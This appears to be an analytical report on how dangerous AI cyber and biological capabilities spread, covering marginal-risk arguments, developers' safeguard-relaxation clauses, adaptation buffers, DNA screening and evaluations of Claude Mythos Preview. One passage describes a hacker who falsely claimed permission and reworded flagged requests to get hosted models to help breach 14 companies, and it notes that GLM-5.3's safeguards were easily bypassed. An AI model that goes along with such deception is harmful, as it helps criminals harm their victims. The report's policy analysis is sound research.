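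### Does the cost of running a model hold attackers back?

In April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert argued that an attacker who downloaded a model's weights would still need enough hardware to run it and software that gives it suitable tools. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, though he stressed that this was a rough estimate. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the weights. Lambert expected such models to make the best attackers more powerful without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

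He also expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability. He thought they took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's capabilities, and he welcomed that delay. By August, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he admitted to some "denial" about how Chinese companies kept up. Most of the lags that evaluators measured in 2026 are near or below the 6-month end of his range.

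The hardware argument has some force for a very large model, but the open-weight models that followed were much cheaper to run than Lambert's estimate suggests. AISI calculated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. So $10,000 would buy more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2. An attacker also doesn't need to own chips, because hosting companies run open-weight models for paying customers. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. A hosting company could watch for abuse, but an attacker who rented bare computing power could avoid that monitoring.

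Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the argument more directly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before users receive them. The researchers had GLM-5.3 work out which flaws these fixes repaired, and it built working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Opening a web page could have given an attacker access to a victim's files and saved passwords. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing power, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford and which is a tenth of what Lambert thought it would cost to run a Mythos-sized model for a day.

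Running costs also keep falling. At Epoch AI's rate of five to ten times a year, a $10,000 job will cost $1,000 after 12 to 17 months. In August 2025, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Running costs therefore seem to slow the spread of a capability for months, or perhaps a year or two. They matter more to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets at once than to someone who wants to attack one.

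Skill is probably a stronger limit. The Firefox attacks started from published fixes, which showed where to look, and experienced researchers set up the experiment. In AISI's simulated network, the attacker already has a way in and nobody is defending, yet Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in only one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A competent criminal could overcome some of these failures by stepping in when the model gets stuck, but a novice often couldn't.

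Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work, which don't get cheaper when someone publishes a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results, so planners shouldn't assume that biological capabilities will also spread within four to seven months.

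## Should a developer relax its safeguards once rivals offer the same capability?

When an open-weight model catches up with a hosted one, the hosted model's safeguards protect the public less than they used to. If a company's model refuses to write exploits but an equally good model is free to download, a criminal can switch to that one. The refusals still hinder legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate its own break-in.

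That is the argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Absolute risk is the total risk from a capability across all sources. If ten equally dangerous models are already available, an eleventh may have a marginal risk close to zero while the absolute risk stays as high as before.

The argument for relaxing safeguards depends on the rival model being equally capable. GLM-5.3 is much worse than Astra at building exploits, so its availability is a poor reason to relax Astra's safeguards, though it might justify relaxing some on an older model. It also matters whether the rival hosts its model or publishes the weights. A company can add filters to a model it hosts, and a government can order that model offline, but nobody can recall published weights. A developer therefore can't justify publishing weights by pointing to hosted rivals, because its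 release would permanently change what everyone else has to plan for.

### What the companies have written down

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, it applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

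- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it

The third condition is probably the most useful, because outsiders can check it. The second doesn't put a number on "meaningfully" or set a date from which to measure the increase. The fourth does limit the damage, because if every company followed it, safeguards could fall towards the level of the least careful developer but not below it. That level may be very low, however. When the rival is an open-weight model that anyone can retrain to stop refusing, almost any filter is more protective.

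Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers those models whenever it judges a new model's safeguards. The framework doesn't require a special announcement when rivals' models change the decision.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough mitigations. Relaxing a safeguard under the first framework presumably wouldn't excuse OpenAI from this requirement, though OpenAI has a large say in what counts as acceptable. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may proceed only if they find the risks stemming from the model acceptable, and they largely set the criteria themselves.

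Anthropic's terms have changed more. Williams and Freund trace the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this, saying that Anthropic might lower its protections, while urging the US government to act, if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

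An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
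- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

All three would make Anthropic do more. None covers a rival that is close behind and has weak safeguards, the case in which an argument from marginal risk is most tempting. In that case Anthropic may go ahead, though it promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless.

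If Anthropic goes ahead partly on those grounds while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. These rules require more process than OpenAI's clause, but they are less demanding in substance because they set no minimum for safeguards relative to the rival's.

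Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that some mitigations lose much of their value if other developers don't adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they do. Meta set its threshold at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which already requires comparing the model with what else is available, so it needed no separate clause about rivals.

### Has any company used such a clause?

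No developer appears to have publicly relaxed its safeguards for this reason. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards requires an announcement, and the company doesn't appear to have made one by early December.

OpenAI could already plausibly argue that the clause applies. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on Firefox from published fixes, and researchers easily got around its safeguards. OpenAI nevertheless made Astra's safeguards much stricter than those on its earlier models.

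This is only weak evidence of restraint, because a company that writes its own policy can change it without using the clause. Anthropic did that in February 2026, when it dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable and gave competition as the main reason. Williams and Freund think this was better than keeping the promise and relying on the footnote, because that would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding.

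### Five developers who each add almost nothing

Suppose five developers offer the same dangerous capability without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. If any one developer withdraws, the attacker uses another and the total risk is unchanged. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero. These marginal risks add up to zero, even though the five developers would eliminate the total risk if they all withdrew.

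This result assumes that the models are perfect substitutes, that users can switch between them freely, and that each developer treats the other four as fixed. The third assumption is the most questionable. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded fit that description, but the risks from four hosted models do not, because their developers are all making the same calculation and each could still decide differently.

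The picture changes if the developers have safeguards that sometimes fail. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that an attacker gets past developer *i*'s safeguards, and suppose the failures are independent. The chance that at least one model helps is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃)(1 − *q*₄)(1 − *q*₅).

The table starts with every *q* at 20 percent.

| What the developers do | Chance that at least one model helps |
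|---|---|
| All five keep their safeguards | 67% |
| One withdraws its model | 59% |
| One halves its failure rate | 63% |
| All five halve their failure rates | 41% |
| One removes its safeguards | 100% |

One developer's extra care makes little difference here, but one developer's carelessness makes a great deal. A company could correctly calculate that its model adds only 8 percentage points to the risk, and then wrongly conclude that it can safely drop the safeguards, which would add 33. The two figures are both zero only if somebody else has already released an unguarded equal. (In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, since someone who can get past one company's filters can probably get past another's. That would make the starting total lower than 67 percent.)

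A fixed limit on each model's failure rate would stop developers from citing one another to justify weaker safeguards. If the limit were 5 percent, the chance that at least one of five developers' safeguards failed would be up to 23 percent. With twenty developers, the same limit would allow a 64 percent chance, so a regulator concerned with the combined risk would have to tighten the limit as the number of developers grew. Keeping the combined risk for five developers below 10 percent would require each to keep its failure rate to about 2 percent.

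A fixed limit on the total has a different problem. Once an equally capable model without safeguards is available, the total is 100 percent whatever a careful company does. If the limit forced that company to withdraw, the company would lose its business without protecting anyone from this capability. Anthropic's complaint about its old policy is strongest in this case.

### Ten small increases

In the second example, a rule allows each new release to increase the existing risk by up to 10 percent. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk more than doubles by the eighth release and reaches about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰) by the tenth, even though each release followed the rule.

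Risk compounds because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The example also assumes that the new risks don't overlap, that every developer uses its whole allowance, and that nobody improves the defences in the meantime.

| Rule or assumption | Risk after ten releases (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Each release adds 10% of the current risk | 2.6 |
| Each release adds 10% of the original risk | 2.0 |
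| As in the first row, but defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release | 1.6 |
| All releases together may add 10% | 1.1 |

Keeping the baseline fixed helps less than one might expect, because ten developers can still each use their own allowance. A shared limit works much better, but somebody would have to divide it among developers, and the first release might use it all. Better defences can also hold the risk steady if they reduce it by about 9 percent after each release.

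In the first example, each developer seems to contribute nothing because the models overlap. In the second, the contributions don't overlap, but the test misses how they add up. Real releases are probably somewhere in between, since a new model partly replaces what attackers already had and partly improves on it.

Some capability thresholds already have a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons. But the decision about which safeguards a model over the threshold needs can still shift over time.

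### Would the clause start a race to the bottom?

Critics responded to OpenAI's clause the day after it appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that they objected to one sentence, in which OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the sentence to mean that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that it could change any of its safety promises.

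The sentence comes from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, and the next sentence gives the conditions. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. That answers part of the criticism, since a company that follows the clause can't undercut anyone. It doesn't answer Marcus's point about who decides, because OpenAI confirms the facts, judges the overall risk and interprets "more protective", and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

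Critics of Anthropic's change had a stronger complaint because they had believed its promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was always conditional, but say Anthropic let people think otherwise. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

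Anthropic replies that restraint by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this, but point to a benefit missing from the argument. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted the collective action Anthropic says is missing. They add that a company that believes Anthropic's argument should push harder for regulation.

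Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared standards on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, they argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had hurt its competitive position.

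### Six weeks' delay and two or three days' difference

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that offers a rough test of the claim that one developer's restraint changes little. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had clarified in the spring that it was free to pause development even when its policy didn't require it.

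The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, so on timing, the estimate supports the claim. A utility that needs years to replace its control systems would gain almost nothing from such a short delay.

But the estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and it covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or less likely to sabotage its work, the public benefits even though those capabilities arrive at almost the same time. The estimate also doesn't cover relaxing safeguards on a model people can already use, and the first table showed that removing caution can have very different effects from adding it.

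Delays by several companies can have a large combined effect even if each delay alone has a small one. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability on day 0, day 3 and day 60. If only the leader waits six weeks, the second company gets there on day 3, and the world gains three days. If only the second company waits, the world gains nothing. If both wait, the capability arrives on day 42. Each company's delay seems to achieve almost nothing when considered alone, for the same reason that each of the five developers seemed to add no risk.

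How many companies must join a delay depends on how close behind the others are. If a third company would have reached the capability on day 10, a delay by the first two would gain only ten days. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so a six-week delay by all the leading closed developers would probably not have let an open-weight developer overtake them. OpenAI wants companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to change the companies' incentives and monitor what they do.

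## What would mitigations planned around diffusion consist of?

A delay does more good if people use the extra time to prepare. Toner bases her alternative to permanent restrictions on this idea. During the adaptation buffer, the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, hospitals, utilities and governments can strengthen whatever the capability would threaten.

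Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with better forecasting, so that it starts earlier, and limited delays in access, so that it ends later. As an example of forecasting, some AI companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon, and the results can give warning before a model is good enough to be dangerous. To delay access, Toner supports the usual practice of keeping the newest models private for a while before anyone publishes an open equivalent.

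### Thirteen months for an eighteen-month job

Suppose forecasters see a capability coming *F* months before any model has it. It becomes widely available *L* months after it first appears, and the defences against it take *D* months to build. If work starts on the day of the forecast, attackers have the capability for

*G* = *D* − (*F* + *L*)

months before the defences are ready. With four months' warning, nine months of spread and an 18-month job, the buffer is 13 months and the gap is five.

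| What changes | Time for defenders | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 months | 5 months |
| The forecast comes three months earlier | 16 months | 2 months |
| Wide availability comes three months later | 16 months | 2 months |
| Both | 19 months | None, with a month to spare |
| The defences take 12 months to build | 13 months | None, with a month to spare |
| Nobody starts until the first model appears | 9 months | 9 months |
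| The capability spreads in four months | 8 months | 10 months |

A month of earlier warning and a month of delay count equally in this formula, but they have different drawbacks. An earlier forecast doesn't stop anyone from using AI, but it is more likely to be wrong, and officials can ignore it. A delay works even if nobody believed the forecast, but it applies only to developers who agree to it or whom a government can force to comply, and one company can end it by publishing its model's weights. Closing the gap through forecasting alone would require predicting the capability nine months ahead instead of four.

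The last row is the most worrying, because four months is the shortest lag that evaluators measured for hacking in 2026. With a lag that short, a few months of extra warning or delay would help, but the defences would also have to take much less than 18 months to put in place.

Closing part of the gap can still be very useful. Suppose utilities finish the work at a steady rate over the 18 months. When the capability becomes widely available, 5/18 of them, or 28 percent, are still unprotected, and that share falls to zero over the next five months. The average utility is therefore exposed for *G*²/2*D*, or about 0.7 months. If the gap shrinks to two months, average exposure falls to about 0.1 months, a reduction of 84 percent. This estimate is too optimistic if attackers can tell which utilities are unprotected, or if the slowest utilities are also the most important. Other defences hardly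 work until they are nearly complete, because an attacker can look for the one place that doesn't have them.

### Choosing what to build

The table sorts measures against two threats into the three categories that Bernardi and colleagues use: avoidance of an attempt, defence against it and remedy after it succeeds. Most of the measures come from their paper or from Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert and that her measures are a sketch.

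| | Release of a known virus made with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on a power utility |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Sellers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers | Countries cooperate to find and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | People at risk already have protective equipment or a broadly effective vaccine | Utilities isolate control systems, fix flaws and replace unsupported equipment |
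| Remedy | Health services detect the outbreak early and scale up vaccines and treatments | Hospitals have backup power, and utilities have rehearsed a restart |

Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle for choosing among such measures. People first identify and forecast the risks. They then compare possible responses, including how much each would interfere with legitimate uses. Finally, they carry out the best ones and measure the results, which they use in the next assessment.

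Information for the first step can come from registers of large training runs, tests before release, data on how customers use a model, or reports of incidents. The sources that become available later are usually more reliable, but waiting for them uses up the buffer.

The third step may fail even when experts know what to do. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were well known. The public, companies and governments have to share an understanding of the problem, institutions need money and skilled staff, and some measures work only if several countries adopt them.

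### Who checks a DNA order

In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already started. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough to start work.

An obvious place to intervene is the sale of synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order online. Sellers can verify customers' identities and compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms. Until recently, the US government left this screening voluntary. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting by *Science*. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory. It takes effect in stages over 340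 days, so it won't fully apply until October 2027, about two and a half years after Toner wrote.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker might order shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only to new machines, and that there are ways to make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. The policy also gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) much of the work but not enough money for it. Esvelt also expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

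A privately funded attacker falls outside the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with an existing bill. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed in January, would have the Commerce Department regulate the security of DNA synthesis. Sellers would have to screen both orders and customers, whoever funds the research, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on who may sell in the United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

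Some dangerous orders could still get through even if efforts to improve DNA screening met their targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would get through about 28 percent of the time, and one who knew which supplier to choose would always get through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want companies to disclose little about who might let an order pass. Their remaining target is to keep DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

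Screening therefore needs to be backed up by other measures. Gronvall calls it only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes recommendations on detection, attribution, response and recovery as well as prevention. Health agencies, drug manufacturers and hospitals are responsible for much of that work, and none of it depends on which company's model an attacker used.

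### When a repair takes six weeks

In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), signed on 22 June, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies warn that AI will transform attack and defence within months. They tell boards and executives, who control the budgets, to act quickly. Their advice is mostly familiar: disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing security fixes faster, replacing equipment that its maker no longer supports, limiting who can log in, and rehearsing for a successful attack.

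Installing fixes faster may not be enough. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* cites data suggesting that attackers now start to exploit a flaw less than a day, on average, after it becomes public. For flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, the median time to a complete repair has risen from 32 to 43 days. The two figures come from different collections of flaws, but they suggest that attackers often have several weeks to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A utility that halved a 43-day repair time could still be exposed for about three weeks.

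For a small utility, it may be better to make sure attackers can't reach a flaw at all. Isolating a control system works against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it keeps working as attackers' models improve. But engineers can then no longer log in from home, and a small utility may not be able to afford to replace old equipment. The Five Eyes statement acknowledges that operational systems often have long update cycles.

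AI can speed up some of this work, and defenders have advantages, including legitimate access to their own systems. But a rural utility that receives a powerful model and a list of 500 possible flaws may not know which are real. Aspen Digital warns that a programme offering models without help checking the results "delivers noise without signal". It wants the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to supply a catalogue of useful tools, along with training and tested examples.

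### A framework that starts with a date

A company uses its safety framework to assess what its model can do. Planners would use a framework for diffusion to estimate when a specified group of people will be able to do something dangerous, and to decide what has to be ready by then. The table uses invented entries to show what such a framework might contain for attacks on power utilities.

| Part | Example |
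|---|---|
| Capability forecast | A small criminal group with some hacking experience could black out a badly defended utility |
| Date of wide availability | An even chance within 13 months, and a one in ten chance within eight |
| Defence plan | Utilities isolate their control systems by month 12. A regulator checks the work, and a named fund pays for the smallest utilities |
| Staged access | Makers of control software get the newest models first, then utilities with support, then everyone else |

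The forecast has to cover more than new models. Goemans and colleagues note that people can gain capability by obtaining restricted assets, such as biological data, even if the model stays the same. Forecasters would therefore need to watch for leaked datasets and better software as well as new open-weight releases, and revise the forecast date whenever something changes.

A range of dates is more useful than a single one. If planners aim for the even-chance date in the example, there is a 50% chance that attackers will get the capability before defenses are ready. Aiming for month eight would be safer but more expensive. Planners could reserve the early deadline for cheap measures that are worth having anyway, such as offline backups, and start replacing equipment once the forecast is firmer. But the expensive work usually takes longest, so waiting for certainty could leave too little time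 to finish it.

Each task in the plan needs an owner, because most of the work falls outside AI companies and a deadline means little if the plan says only that "society" should prepare. Planners also need to measure progress. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes that they define the outcome they want and the capacities likely to influence it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends this approach to developers of AI agents. A popular product makes society more vulnerable if customers come to depend on it, so its developer should have duties in the plan too.

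Staged access would let defenders use a capability while attackers still lack it. But more users mean more chances of a leak, and somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. The Stimson Center calls the current limits on access to Mythos excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

### How much of this exists?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closest to a plan of this kind for cyberattacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order gave the Treasury and three other bodies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws and threats. CISA and others also had 30 days to extend defensive tools to states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency and its partners had 60 days to develop secret tests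 that identify models with advanced cyber abilities.

The order also provides for staged access. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains that developers can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" and give them a new model early to protect critical infrastructure. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies should help to get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This would extend early access beyond the large companies that Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing, its own programme for defenders.

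But the trigger is still a particular frontier model, and the order doesn't call for an estimate of when attackers will be able to download an equivalent. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the trusted partners do, and developers take part voluntarily. Even if that month delayed wide availability, it would only reduce the gap in the worked example from five months to four.

Funding is the other weakness. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury didn't specifically request money for the clearinghouse for the next financial year. The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Aspen Digital found no public explanation of how it would help organisations that can't afford to repair the flaws it tells them about. The Congressional Research Service also says that a central store of information about flaws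 would attract hackers.

The biological plans have different gaps. Sentinel Bio's targets are measurable and dated, but the date is a goal for suppliers, not a forecast of attackers' capabilities. The November screening policy has owners and a timetable but covers only part of the market. No existing programme for either threat appears to combine all four parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

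### Is delay the goal, or a way to buy time?

People who agree that dangerous capabilities spread still disagree about how hard to resist that spread. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued for nonproliferation in a 2025 paper to which Toner was partly responding. They want governments to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, developers to secure the weights of dangerous models, and hosted models to have strong safeguards. Toner describes their aim as stopping terrorists and other malicious users from ever getting AI that could cause a catastrophe.

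The best argument for their strategy is that defenders may lose even with plenty of warning. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that using AI to design and release a biological weapon could be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, even if governments had far more computing power than the attackers. Engineers can't easily shut down some infrastructure to repair it, and a virus keeps spreading after the first mistake. If *D* is several years for a threat that could kill millions, closing the gap may require a very long delay.

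Enforcement is the main problem with nonproliferation, since it becomes more invasive as training gets cheaper. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that serious enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and even access to hosted ones. Governments would then need continuing power over which models companies may release. Nuclear nonproliferation took international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though nuclear material is hard to obtain. Their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that relying on restrictions leaves society badly exposed if someone leaks a model's weights.

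Mitigations planned around diffusion would also require cooperation between rivals. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, suggests that the United States and China should agree on common safeguards, so that an attacker can't use whichever country's models are less restricted. Michael O'Hanlon replies in the same collection that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear facilities, which have large, distinctive sites. He still thinks sharing information about dangerous groups and screening buyers of synthetic DNA are worthwhile.

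Toner accepts some of the same tools for a limited time. She thinks many people who call for nonproliferation would, if pressed, settle for delaying open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. These people are often at least as worried about losing control of AI as about misuse.

Toner's buffers may be too short to use. With four months' warning and the four to seven months that hacking abilities took to spread in 2026, defenders would have eight to 11 months. DNA screening alone is taking much longer than that. Toner also admits that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer.

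Keeping a model private doesn't guarantee a buffer either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both hosted models with safeguards, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten requests, which he reworded to get around the safeguards. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

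Kapoor and Narayanan agree that resilience should come first. They note that programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and gained more than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Screening DNA orders or paying people to report flaws helps whether or not an attacker uses AI, so much of the money would be well spent even if the forecasts were wrong.

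Their cyber example is less reassuring for organisations that can't act on what the tools find. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at real risk. The most serious objection to their strategy is that governments haven't paid for it. They concede this and blame a political system that has too many ways to block action and makes it far easier for a president to restrict an AI company than for Congress to fund and coordinate thousands of local improvements. The unfunded clearinghouse and the burden on NIST support their diagnosis but also make it risky to rely on resilience alone.

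Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary government testing before release could give defenders useful time, and that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. So the practical disagreement is largely about how long to restrict access and what to do meanwhile. In the worked example, delaying wide availability by a year would let the utilities finish protecting their systems seven months before it instead of five months after, provided that they had started work and could pay for it. Otherwise, the systems would still be unprotected when attackers gained access a year later.

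## What did Claude Mythos Preview show about the time available?

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use the adaptation buffer much as Toner recommends. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model off general sale and let selected organisations use it to fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

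### Fifty organisations get a head start

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

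The model had already found thousands of serious flaws that software developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

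Anthropic also had no safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. It acknowledged that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Anthropic could therefore hope to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, but probably not close it. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was a little longer than it appears from the public dates.

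### What the British tests found

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to compare open-weight models. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also set shorter exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

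Claude Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would have done against the industrial equipment. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. A power utility reassured by the April result would have had to reconsider within weeks, even though Anthropic hadn't announced a new model.

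Neither network has active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

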